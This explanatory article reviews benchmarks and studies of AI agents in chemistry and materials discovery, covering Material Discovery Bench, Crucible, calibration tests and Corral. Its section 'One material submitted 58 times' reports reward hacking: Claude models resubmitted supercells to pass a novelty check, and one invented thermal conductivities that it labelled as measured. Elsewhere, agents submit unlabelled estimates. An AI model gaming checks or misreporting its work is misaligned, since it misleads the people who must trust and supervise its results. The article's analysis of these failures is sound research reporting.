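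So the share of the 68,000 candidates that are real superconductors could plausibly range from a small fraction to a large majority. Making and testing a few dozen, chosen at random from those that an arc furnace can produce, would narrow that range far more than any further test of the classifier. Even a quarter of the candidates would be 17,000 superconductors, several times the number in SuperCon. 赵 reports that DAMO has opened its predictions for all 2.4 million crystals to other researchers and that most candidates remain untested. *ElementsClaw*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, lists the same four new superconductors and no others.

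### A search for insulators that conduct heat

In Material Discovery Bench, Discovered Materials asks models to find new dielectrics (electrically insulating materials) that let heat escape from stacked chips. Chip designers would like to stack memory directly on top of processors, so that data travels a shorter distance and moving it takes less energy. The layers in the stack need a dielectric between their wires, but the usual ones trap heat.

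| Property | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity | Above 20 watts per metre per kelvin | Carries heat out of the stack |
| Dielectric constant | Below 10 | Limits the energy that neighbouring wires waste on each other |
| Young's modulus | At least 20 gigapascals | Resists stretching and squeezing |
| Shear modulus | At least 6 gigapascals | Resists sideways distortion |
| Dynamic stability | Atoms return to their places after a small push | Prevents the crystal from falling apart on its own |

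For comparison, ordinary silica glass conducts heat at about 1.4 watts per metre per kelvin. A single run of the benchmark uses between 30 and 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). All seven models found materials that met the requirements in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, averaging four per run, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna found the fewest, averaging 1.3.

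A crystal can be dynamically stable even if its atoms would have lower energy in another arrangement. Diamond is dynamically stable, for example, although graphite has slightly lower energy at normal pressure. ElementsClaw also rejected candidates that could lose more than 0.05 electronvolts per atom by turning into other compounds. The benchmark's listed requirements include no such limit, so a model can satisfy them with a crystal that is very hard to make from real ingredients.

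### More than 500 materials and one plausible recipe

For every material, the model also had to write a recipe for growing it as a thin film. Specialists in film deposition, from PhDs to professors, wrote the criteria for a good recipe, and a language model graded each recipe against them. Discovered Materials says the specialists reviewed and calibrated this grading. The company has published a breakdown for four of the models.

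| Model | Materials found per run | Critically flawed | Possible to attempt, unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 65 (81%) | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 143 (88%) | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 214 (96%) | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

"Critically flawed" means that a reviewer would not attempt the recipe. The verdicts add up to 510 recipes, of which 465 (91 percent) were critically flawed. (For the two Claude models, the verdicts add up to slightly more than the 160 and 222 new materials that the company reports.) The company singles out Opus 5 and Kimi K3 for recipes that were often critically flawed or dangerous to try.

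GPT-5.6 Sol fairly clearly produced a smaller share of critically flawed recipes, but its lead in the last column could be due to chance. If Fable 5 produced plausible recipes at the same rate, one in 80, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of finding none among its 163.

The most common flaw was the lack of a reasonable route to the intended phase. For example, depositing carbon atoms on a hot surface usually yields graphite or a disordered film instead of diamond, because the atoms settle into whatever arrangement is easiest to reach. Diamond growers solve this with a hydrogen plasma, which removes graphite faster than it removes diamond. For an entirely new crystal, someone has to find an equivalent method. A recipe with the right elements, the right proportions and an instruction to heat to 800°C can look complete but omit the step needed to form the intended phase.

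*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for such gaps. It argues that the texts used to train language models leave out failed experiments and the practical knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down. A published paper normally gives the recipe that worked, so even thousands of papers may contain very few accounts of why the right ingredients produced the wrong crystal. Gemini's first-attempt successes at Duke were all with well-studied semiconductors, which fits this explanation.

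Differences between the tasks partly explain the contrast with ElementsClaw. The superconductors are alloys of metals that mix when they melt, the team already had a standard way to make them, and the agent had instructions to exclude anything that needed high pressure or extreme furnace conditions. The dielectrics had to be thin films of new crystals, often far from their most stable form, and the models had to work out how to make them. A laboratory can therefore improve its odds before any recipe exists by limiting the search to materials its own equipment can make.

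### What a bad recipe costs

Discovered Materials says that a laboratory experiment takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. At $300 per attempt, trying all 510 recipes once would cost about $150,000. Trying only the 45 that the grader did not consider critically flawed would cost $13,500. The savings would justify losing a few good recipes, provided that good recipes are not too rare and the grader is reliable. An expert can also screen proposals before an experiment runs.

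A failed synthesis wastes money and is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the material cannot exist, that the recipe was poor, or that the furnace was 50 degrees off. For example, if the team that made Hf₂₁Re₂₅ had stopped after mixing the metals in the proportions of the formula, it would have recorded a failure for a compound that it could make quite well with a different ratio. It might also have measured the superconductivity of the HfRe₂ in the mixture and attributed it to the new compound.

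### One material submitted 58 times

Some models also raised their scores without discovering anything. This is called reward hacking, in which a system exploits a gap between what the score measures and what the people who set the task want. Discovered Materials reports several instances, most from Claude models.

In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. A crystal consists of a small block of atoms, the unit cell, that repeats in every direction. Two neighbouring blocks together form a larger cell, called a supercell, which describes the same crystal with twice as many atoms. The benchmark's novelty check tested only whether the submitted cell was new, so each supercell passed as a new material. Claude Opus 5 submitted one material 10 times in a run in the same way.

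The same feature of crystals had caused GPT-5.4 to fail in the ElementsClaw project, where it didn't recognise known superconductors that papers described with a different cell. Standard software can reduce any structure to its smallest repeating block, and a check that did this first would have treated all 58 submissions as one. The automatic check accepted them, and only an inspection of the model's submissions revealed the duplication.

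On another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities. The instructions required "measured" values, meaning ones the model had obtained by running a simulation, and included a notice that the grader would recalculate the numbers. Recalculation is a good defence against invented values because a false value gets no credit, but it did not deter the model in this case.

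The model's own notes show that it made up a value. They include a table of diamanes, diamond-like films a few atomic layers thick with hydrogen on their surfaces. The table gives a thermal conductivity of 684 for a two-layer film and 658 for a four-layer film, both marked as measured. For the three-layer film it gives 660, with the remark "never measured". That number lies between the other two and would raise no suspicion by itself. Catching this kind of error therefore requires the record of which calculations the agent ran, as well as its results.

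The same notes show a milder way of inflating a score. Fable 5 planned to continue the series with more layers because, it wrote, "each distinct composition adds a ~0.74-scoring candidate". These films differ from each other, so they are not duplicates, but a chemist would probably call them one idea. The number of discoveries among the 500 materials therefore depends on whether such variants are counted separately.

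Discovered Materials reports that OpenAI's models did less reward hacking, though they tended to become confused in long runs. A model that reward hacks more often takes more work to supervise, even if its best proposals are good, because someone has to check that each apparent success is real.

### How much weight the benchmark can bear

Discovered Materials, which designed and ran the benchmark and published the results, sells AI agents for materials research, so it has some interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short without further tools. However, the results hardly make the approach it sells look good, and the company has released the benchmark materials for others to examine.

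The grading is the larger uncertainty. When ChemCrow's developers used GPT-4 as a judge, it could not pick out clearly wrong chemistry. Criteria from experts should make a language model a much better judge, and the company says that the flaw the grader cited most often matches what its human reviewers found. But an estimate of the grader's error rate matters a great deal when it approves only one recipe in 510. A grader that wrongly approved one bad recipe in 500 would be extremely accurate, yet it would still approve about one recipe in a set of 510 bad ones.

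The grader may also be too strict. Nobody has reported trying the 465 recipes it rejected most firmly, so some of them might work. An inexpensive check would be to take published recipes that have succeeded in several laboratories, rewrite them in the models' style and mix them with the models' own recipes. The share of these published recipes that the grader rejected would be a direct estimate of how often it rejects good ones.

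In August 2026 the company was still trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. At the end of that month, Evertiq (2026) reported that the company had raised $9 million and quoted its co-founder Akash Ramdas as saying that in the previous three months it had made new thermal materials that performed as well as existing products. His remark, made in a funding announcement, does not establish that the benchmark's recipe worked. By the levels of evidence that apply to any claimed material, the benchmark's dielectrics are still predictions, while six of ElementsClaw's candidates have reached "measured in use", at least to the extent that they superconduct.

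The benchmark's leaderboard covers the GPT-5.6 family and the first Claude 5 models, but not two newer models. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*, reports the release of a stronger Fable on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model with much higher scores in mathematics and science. Both might write better recipes, but high scores on questions with known answers are weak evidence of that, because the models on the leaderboard were already good at finding materials on a computer and had trouble only with how to make them.

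## Crucible and confident answers that measurements contradict

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) sets tasks that chemists have mostly already solved, so ordinary code can grade the answers, whereas Material Discovery Bench relied on a language model to grade recipes that nobody had tried. *Crucible* gave 14 language models working chemistry software, and the best model earned just over half of the available credit. Many wrong answers came with plausible reasons, and some contradicted results the agent had just received from its own tools.

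### Twelve kinds of chemistry task

The benchmark has 1,078 tasks from 18 published datasets. For each task, an agent gets a goal in plain English, some input files and the relevant tools from a set of 75 chemistry tools. It can make between 10 and 100 tool calls, depending on the task. Robotic work runs on a simulator. When an agent tests reaction conditions, it receives the yield that chemists had already measured under those conditions.

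| Task | Needed for full credit | GLM-5.3 | Best of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule | Meets every constraint, or "none" if that is impossible | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Plan a synthesis | Patent route among ten proposals | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Choose reaction conditions | Recorded conditions among ten proposals | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Predict a yield | Within 10 percentage points | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Turn a procedure into a protocol | Matching ingredients, amounts and steps | 0.70 | 0.72 |
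| Optimise a reaction | Highest yield available | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Calculate an energy difference | Within 1 kcal/mol (0.04 electronvolts) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Predict hydration energy or acidity | Within 1 kcal/mol or 1 pKa unit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calculate a reaction barrier | Within 2 kcal/mol | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Simulate moving molecules | Output files pass all checks | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Identify a molecule from spectra | Correct first choice | 0.57 | 0.59 |
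| Interpret instrument data, such as XRD | Correct phases, or a value within tolerance | 0.70 | 0.70 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest overall score, 0.545, followed by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 0.540. All 14 models are open-weight, and the strongest closed models might well do better. The synthesis planning scores understate the models' skill at chemistry, because a workable route gets no credit if it differs from the one in the patent.

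Access to tools at least doubled every model's score. The small model GPT-oss-20b rose from 0.153 to 0.306, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning from 0.148 to 0.302 and GLM-5.3 from 0.239 to 0.545. Some of this gain is automatic, since optimising a reaction requires running experiments and submitting simulation files requires a simulator. But those two kinds of task account for less than a tenth of GLM-5.3's gain.

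The overall score is a poor guide to which model would run a good campaign. Ling-3.0-Flash came twelfth overall but first in optimisation, where

score = (best yield found − yield expected from random search) / (highest possible yield − yield expected from random search)

and anything below zero counts as zero. In one task, GLM-5.3-Flash could test 20 of 264 combinations of ligand, base and additive. It rejected a base called P2Et after a single comparison and used another base in all the experiments that followed. Its best yield was 49.2 percent, whereas 20 random picks would have reached 52.5 percent on average. The four best combinations all contained P2Et, and the top one gave 68.8 percent.

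Prior knowledge also misled some of the stronger models. In a group of palladium-catalysed reactions, the three highest-ranked models started with the well-known ligands XPhos or SPhos and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, which gave the highest average yield in most tasks.

### Three wrong answers, step by step

In one task, GLM-5.3 had to predict the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction with an isoxazole (a small ring compound) added to the mixture.

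1. It considered that the isoxazole might poison the catalyst by binding to the palladium.
2. It dismissed this idea as "speculative" and called the additive "mostly innocuous".
3. It predicted a yield of 80 percent, in line with its general expectations for such reactions. The measured yield was 0.5 percent.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same mistake with another isoxazole, predicting an 88 percent yield for a reaction that gave 1 percent, although it had recalled that some additives in the original experiments were inhibitors. None of its seven tool calls returned any information about yields.

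The 14 models made 140 predictions for reactions with yields below 20 percent, and only one came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. Every model's average prediction was too high. Answering 83 percent every time would have scored 0.26, the same as the best model, although choosing that number requires knowing the answers. This bias fits Bisht and colleagues' argument that the texts used to train language models leave out failed experiments.

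A second example concerns the energy difference between two shapes of the same molecule. Quantum chemists often calculate this difference using several increasingly detailed descriptions of the electrons, called basis sets, then extrapolate to the value a perfectly detailed description would give.

1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations for this extrapolation.
2. The tool rejected four of them because they exceeded the computing budget.
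3. The agent noted that the remaining results were "not enough" for the extrapolation.
4. It estimated the missing energy by scaling a correction it had calculated for the other shape, and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value.

The estimate might have been acceptable if the agent had labelled it as one. A chemist who saw only the number would assume the planned calculations had finished.

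The third example resembles the A-Lab's problem with identifying powders. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to name the crystalline phases in a product from its XRD pattern. It correctly found calcium carbonate and some peaks that matched nothing in its library. When it added calcium hydrogen phosphate (CaHPO₄) to the fit, the mismatch fell only from 0.138 to 0.128, and the software broadened that compound's peaks to the limit of its settings. The agent concluded that the phosphate was "not a real phase", but still listed it in the final answer because it expected that product from the ingredients it had assumed.

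### Tasks with no solution

Seven of the design tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to submit "none". Across the 14 models, agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a constraint "cannot be satisfied".

The scoring may encourage this. A wrong molecule and a wrong "none" both score zero, and nearly all of the 163 design tasks have a solution, so an agent that is unsure should always submit a molecule. That doesn't justify submitting one when the agent has worked out that the task is impossible. In a laboratory, a bad proposal is worse than no proposal, so a test for laboratory use should deduct points for wrong answers.

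Developers can produce impossible tasks in large numbers. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a method that finds the tools used in every successful run of a task and removes them. A materials laboratory could do the same by asking an agent to identify a powder without access to XRD. Someone would still have to check that the agent could not find the answer another way, because a tool used in every successful run may not be essential.

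### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers ask a model to estimate its probability of success on each task, group the tasks by that estimate and count the successes in each group. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) did this with 87 open conjectures in mathematics.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
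| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model solved nine conjectures, though its own estimates implied about 54. The simplest measure of this gap is

overconfidence = average stated probability − share of successes

which here is 62 − 10 = 52 percentage points. Another common measure is the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.351, so its estimates were worse than saying 50 percent every time.

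Its confidence estimates still helped to distinguish the conjectures it solved from those it didn't. If one solved and one unsolved conjecture were picked at random, the solved one would have the higher estimate 71 percent of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that agents' stated confidence helps to rank their answers but is too high to use as a probability. A laboratory with enough past results could correct for this. If proposals that an agent rated at 80 percent have succeeded 38 percent of the time, staff can treat its next 80 percent rating as a 38 percent chance of success.

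For laboratory experiments, a model's confidence may not even indicate which of its predictions are more likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models and a group of human specialists could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time and the specialists about 20 percent, with chemistry the hardest subject for both. Both groups also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The specialists' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the results they rated least predictable to 80 percent on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave.

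The specialists' ratings were also better than the models' own at predicting which questions the models would get right. This suggests that researchers could take the simple precaution of asking a chemist how predictable an experiment is before showing them the agent's forecast. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and Sehwag and colleagues did not let them search the web.

### Asking agents to find faults

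In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested whether an agent that has finished a task judges its success better than one that has not started (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*). They used 100 software-repair tasks that required changes to about four files on average. One agent wrote the repair, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it worked.

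| Model | Actual success | Estimate before starting | Estimate after reviewing the repair | Estimate after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished work did not help agents tell good repairs from bad ones, and may have made them slightly worse at it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer.

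Telling reviewers to look for faults reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85 percent chance of success. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the repair a 25 percent chance. The repair failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, so they did not help the agent tell the two apart. With the other two models, estimates fell further for bad repairs, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. Fault-finding reviews also cost about twice as much.

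Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. In 87 percent of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

These were difficult tasks, and models can be underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' confidence averaged 80.5 percent on the easiest questions of one test, but they were right 92 percent of the time. Calibration also differs among newer models. *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to forecast the results of experiments they had designed, and GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were too high while those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. A laboratory therefore needs to measure calibration for its own model and kind of task. Training may eventually help, but the method in *Can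 an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has so far worked only for small models in text-based games.

### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the explanation does little to show whether the answer is right. Sehwag and colleagues found that most models predicted experimental results less accurately when they first wrote their own background notes. Notes written by specialists raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

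*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how an agent's explanations can prolong a mistake. A researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used GPT and Claude models to simulate the growth of graphene from methane in a hot tube. In one version of the simulation, graphene covered the surface about 200 times too fast. Over three revisions, the agent defended its results with a standard chemical engineering argument that compares reaction speed with gas flow, and did not find the errors in its equations.

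In another version, methane disappeared from the gas for no physical reason. The rate at which the gas carries methane should depend on ρuY, where ρ is the gas density, u its velocity and Y the fraction of methane. The agents left out ρ, although the density changes about fourfold between the cold inlet and the hot zone. Methane fell by up to 73 percent, which looked just like a real surface reaction.

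The researchers had set a test in advance that could expose this error. With the surface reaction switched off, the methane fraction should be the same everywhere. This was a single case study, but it shows how beginners can check a simulation even if they can't judge the agent's argument or spot the faulty equation.

### Calculations that can converge to the wrong state

Standard DFT starts from a single arrangement of the electrons. In some molecules, including many that contain transition metals, several arrangements matter at once, so chemists use "multireference" methods that combine them. These methods require choosing an active space, the small set of electrons and orbitals that the calculation treats in most detail. With a poor choice, the calculation can finish normally but describe a different electronic state from the one the chemist wanted.

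In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) had Claude Opus 5 do this work in September. The agent had to calculate 558 excitation energies, the energies needed to raise a molecule to a higher electronic state, for 84 molecules. The reference values came from similar calculations by experts, so the test measured whether the agent could match an expert, but not whether either one's values were physically accurate.

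In one version of the test, the agent also had a "decision ladder", a list of common problems in order of priority with suggested remedies. It could overrule the ladder if it recorded its reasons and based them on something that others could check in the output. The agent had to stop and flag a calculation in four situations:

- It had reached the limit of eight attempts and tried every distinct remedy.
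- The result conflicted with the literature too strongly to explain.
- The data appeared to be corrupted.
- The computing system had failed in a way that the ladder did not cover.

Seeing the same failure twice was not a reason to stop. The rules treated it as evidence that the previous remedy was wrong.

| What the agent had | Energies matched to a reference | Average error (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|
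| Software manual and a literature database | 139 (24.9%) | 0.373 |
| The same, plus the decision ladder | 246 (44.1%) | 0.339 |
| Full details of the published calculations | 378 (67.7%) | 0.023 |

An error of 0.34 electronvolts is large enough to make a molecule that absorbs orange light appear to absorb green. The ladder helped the agent find more states, but there is little sign that it made each result more accurate. For the 109 energies that the agent matched both with and without the ladder, the average error was 0.268 electronvolts with it and 0.242 without.

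These averages also exclude every state that Lee and Rondinelli could not confidently match to a reference. A chemist studying a new molecule has no such reference and would not know which results to exclude. Transition metals, which are central to many catalysts, were the hardest group. Even with the ladder, the agent matched only 10 of the 48 transition-metal energies.

### What software can catch

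Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort mistakes by how easy they are to notice. Suppose a simulation of moving atoms should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds. Steps of 1 femtosecond waste time but do no harm, and steps of 10 make the program crash. With steps of 3, the program finishes and returns plausible but wrong results. They call this a silent error, and it can be found only by inspecting the simulation's instructions.

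Software can catch a silent error if a person has anticipated it and written a rule.

| Mistake | What software can do | What a chemist still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a value after calculations were rejected | Compare the answer with the record of completed runs | Decide whether an estimate is acceptable |
| Naming a phase that barely improves the XRD fit | Reject peaks that reach the width limit | Consider other phases or take another measurement |
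| Losing methane without a reaction | Run the simulation with the reaction switched off | Choose this test in advance |
| Using a basis set unsuited to a negative ion | Require a suitable one whenever the charge is negative | Judge whether the whole method suits the molecule |
| Converging to the wrong electronic state | Flag unexpected energies or symmetries | Examine the orbitals and identify the state |
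| Overlooking a catalyst poison | Flag additives known to cause trouble | Run the reaction with and without the additive |

In Crucible, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the basis-set mistake while calculating a barrier for a reaction of hydroxide, a negative ion. It left out the spread-out functions needed to describe the ion's loosely held electron. Its three main calculations finished normally, but the answer was 10 kcal/mol too low. At room temperature, an error that large in a barrier changes the predicted rate about 20-million-fold. The tool had listed suitable basis sets at the start, but the agent recognised the problem only after it had used up its computing budget.

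Rules work better when code enforces them than when they are given to the agent as advice. Lee and Rondinelli explained in their ladder that two programs average electronic states differently, but the agent often overlooked this when repeating published calculations. The average error was 0.045 electronvolts for the 56 states with mismatched settings and 0.008 for the 22 where the agent had corrected them. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), by contrast, code determines whether a DFT calculation has converged and blocks any change that would reduce the computation required. *LatticeMind* (2026) uses code to catch missing files and badly formatted inputs before a DFT run begins, but experts judge whether the physics is right.

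A check may run correctly but test the wrong thing. In another Crucible task, MiMo-V2.6-Flash considered the right catalyst, DMAP, but wrote the chemical notation for a version with one group attached at a different position. It checked the notation with a program, which confirmed only that the notation described a valid molecule. The agent could have caught the mistake by looking up DMAP by name and comparing its structure with the one it had written.

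## Corral and how agents treat the evidence they gather

In Crucible, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ruled out a phosphate in its sample but still listed it in its answer. LamaLab's *Corral*, an open framework for testing scientific agents, gives some idea of how common such lapses are. In April 2026, its developers published an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs and concluded that agents can carry out scientific procedures but do not reason scientifically. In 68 percent of the runs they examined closely, the agent ignored some of the evidence it had gathered. That figure is easy to misread, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

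### Building a surface and identifying ions

The runs cover eight kinds of task: agents built surfaces for catalysis calculations, simulated the motion of atoms, trained models to predict properties, planned syntheses, worked out hidden electrical circuits, identified molecules from spectra, identified ions in solution and operated a live atomic force microscope. Some of the same researchers had built an earlier benchmark for the microscope. The base models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in two simple scaffolds. One, called ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning before each action. The other lets it call tools without giving reasons.

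The surface task follows a procedure that computational chemists know well.

1. The agent looks up a bulk crystal in the Materials Project and chooses among its known structures.
2. It cuts the crystal along a given plane to make a thin slab, and adds empty space above it.
3. It lists the sites on the slab where a molecule could sit.
4. It places the molecule on one of them and saves the structure for a later simulation.

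Each step has a tool, and the output of one step is the input of the next. The agent has few decisions to make and no theory to test.

In the ion task, the agent receives a solution and has to name the positive ions in it. It can add reagents, filter off solids, measure pH, do flame tests, and look up the colours of common precipitates and flames. A simulator calculates each outcome from thermodynamic data. The sample is limited and every flame test uses a millilitre, so the agent cannot try everything. If adding chloride produces a white solid, for example, the solution could contain silver or lead. Ammonia dissolves silver chloride but not the lead compound, so a chemist would add ammonia next. The agent has to think of such a test and update its conclusions based on the result. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which behave alike.

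| Base model | Scaffold | Surface built correctly | Ions identified, easiest version | Ions identified, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReAct | 100% | 60% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct tool calls | 100% | 56% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 87% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Direct tool calls | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | ReAct | 0% | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Direct tool calls | 100% | 16% | 2% |

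Similarly, with the microscope, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded every time when the instructions specified all the scan settings, and never when it had only an objective and had to choose the scan areas itself. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that agents suit tasks "where we know exactly what we want".

### Turning a run into a graph

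To see how agents reached their answers, the team converted about 620 ReAct records into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled each message as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgment and so on, then in a second pass drew arrows between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted, or from an old hypothesis to its revision. It had to back each label with a quotation from the record. Software then searched the graphs for patterns. A result with no arrow to a later judgment or hypothesis counts as ignored evidence, and a hypothesis with no arrow to a test counts as an untested claim.

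In one run, an agent trying to identify a molecule asked for a list of possible structures and got 20, including the right one. It didn't use the list and instead guessed structures one at a time. In another run, the agent proposed an isopropyl ester and calculated the spectrum it should have. The calculated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured one showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed errors in the calculation and submitted the isopropyl ester.

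| Pattern found at least once in a run | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Claim left untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| One hypothesis checked by several independent tests | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

### What the 68 percent means

An agent that used 19 results and overlooked one would count as having ignored evidence. If an agent gathered 15 results per run and each had a 7 percent chance of going unused, about two-thirds of its runs would contain at least one unused result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of ignored evidence, but it also made the most tool calls and solved the most problems. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate and was much less successful at identifying ions, so a low rate is not a sign of a good agent.

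The 26 percent is also a share of all runs, including those in which the agent's first idea was correct and it had nothing to revise. Later accounts blur this. Science News, for example, writes that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time". A more direct measure of failure to revise is the share of runs with a contradiction that the agent never resolved, which was 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 percent for GPT-4o and 8 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

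The labels themselves are less certain than they look. Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 records and agreed with Claude on 95.7 percent of them, and with each other on 92.6 percent. But they approved nearly every label, and reviewers who approve nearly everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

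Kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, averaged 0.067 between pairs of reviewers. The team prefers a version that assumes reviewers would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, which gives 0.853. The low value shows that the reviewers seldom picked out the same labels as mistaken. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because kappa is known to be unreliable when one answer dominates.

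Missing arrows are a bigger worry, because evidence counts as ignored when it lacks an arrow. Claude had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and it read each record about 20 messages at a time. The average ion run contains 39 messages from the agent alone, so Claude could easily have missed a link between an early flame test and the final answer. Checking the arrows Claude drew would not reveal the ones it left out. The study's appendix also contains two conflicting sets of rates. In its table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revises a hypothesis after refutation in 41 percent of runs, but the accompanying text gives 4 percent. The 4 percent figure may be left over from an earlier round of labelling. If so, the rates depend heavily on the labeller's instructions.

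Two experts provided better support for the general picture by labelling 773 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o by hand, step by step, using a different set of categories. They marked 1,465 steps at which the agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information, and only 176 at which it recognised a dead end and tried something else.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

All these labels describe what an agent wrote, which may not be what drove its decision. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares a reasoning model to someone who can make the right noises for a trainer on the phone without doing any crunches. Science News reports that models sometimes write correct intermediate steps and then give a wrong answer, or write wrong steps and then give a correct one.

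The mismatch can also make an agent look worse than it is. In one of the Corral team's examples, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a data file during a simulation. The graph contains no revision of that belief, so the run counts as one in which the agent never changed its mind. But GPT-4o had corrected the mistake without saying so, because its script in a later attempt pointed to a file inside the folder.

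The written record still matters to a laboratory, because a chemist deciding whether to approve an experiment has nothing else to go on. Evidence that the agent used without mentioning it is as hard to check as evidence it ignored.

The study gives no comparable rates for human scientists. Chemists also run tests they don't need and hold on to favourite ideas, but published papers leave most of this out. Researchers could find out whether 68 percent is unusual by asking a few dozen chemists to think aloud while solving the same ion problems, then labelling their transcripts in the same way. Until someone does that, the figure describes how these agents work but is not evidence that they reason less scientifically than people do.

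### One success in four tries, or four in four

An agent that solves a problem on Tuesday may fail at it on Wednesday, and two measures describe this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent trials succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p,

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 50 percent success rate can be advertised as scoring about 94 percent on Pass@4 (1 − 0.5⁴), which requires at least one success in four trials, or about 6 percent on Pass^4 (0.5⁴), which requires all four to succeed.

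| Success rate per trial | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

Pass@k is relevant only if someone can tell which of the four answers is right. This is easy for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but for an unknown powder, telling which answer is right may be the entire difficulty. In that case, a laboratory needs something much closer to Pass^k.

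In the tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses, the Corral team found that Pass^k, the share of sets of k trials in which every trial succeeds, fell below 10 percent by the fourth trial. This is mostly a consequence of middling success rates, because the team drew the earlier runs for this experiment from tasks with success rates between 20 and 80 percent. Even at 80 percent, only 41 percent of sets of four would be all successes. The result still shows that a single success on such a task is poor evidence of reliability.

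The same experiment tested whether a good start helps by replaying the opening steps of an earlier successful run in the live environment and letting a new run continue from there. In tasks like surface building, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate above normal. In ion identification and spectroscopy, early steps made little difference. The agent improved markedly only when it was given all but the last step or two, by which point most of the evidence had been gathered and most of the interpretation was done.

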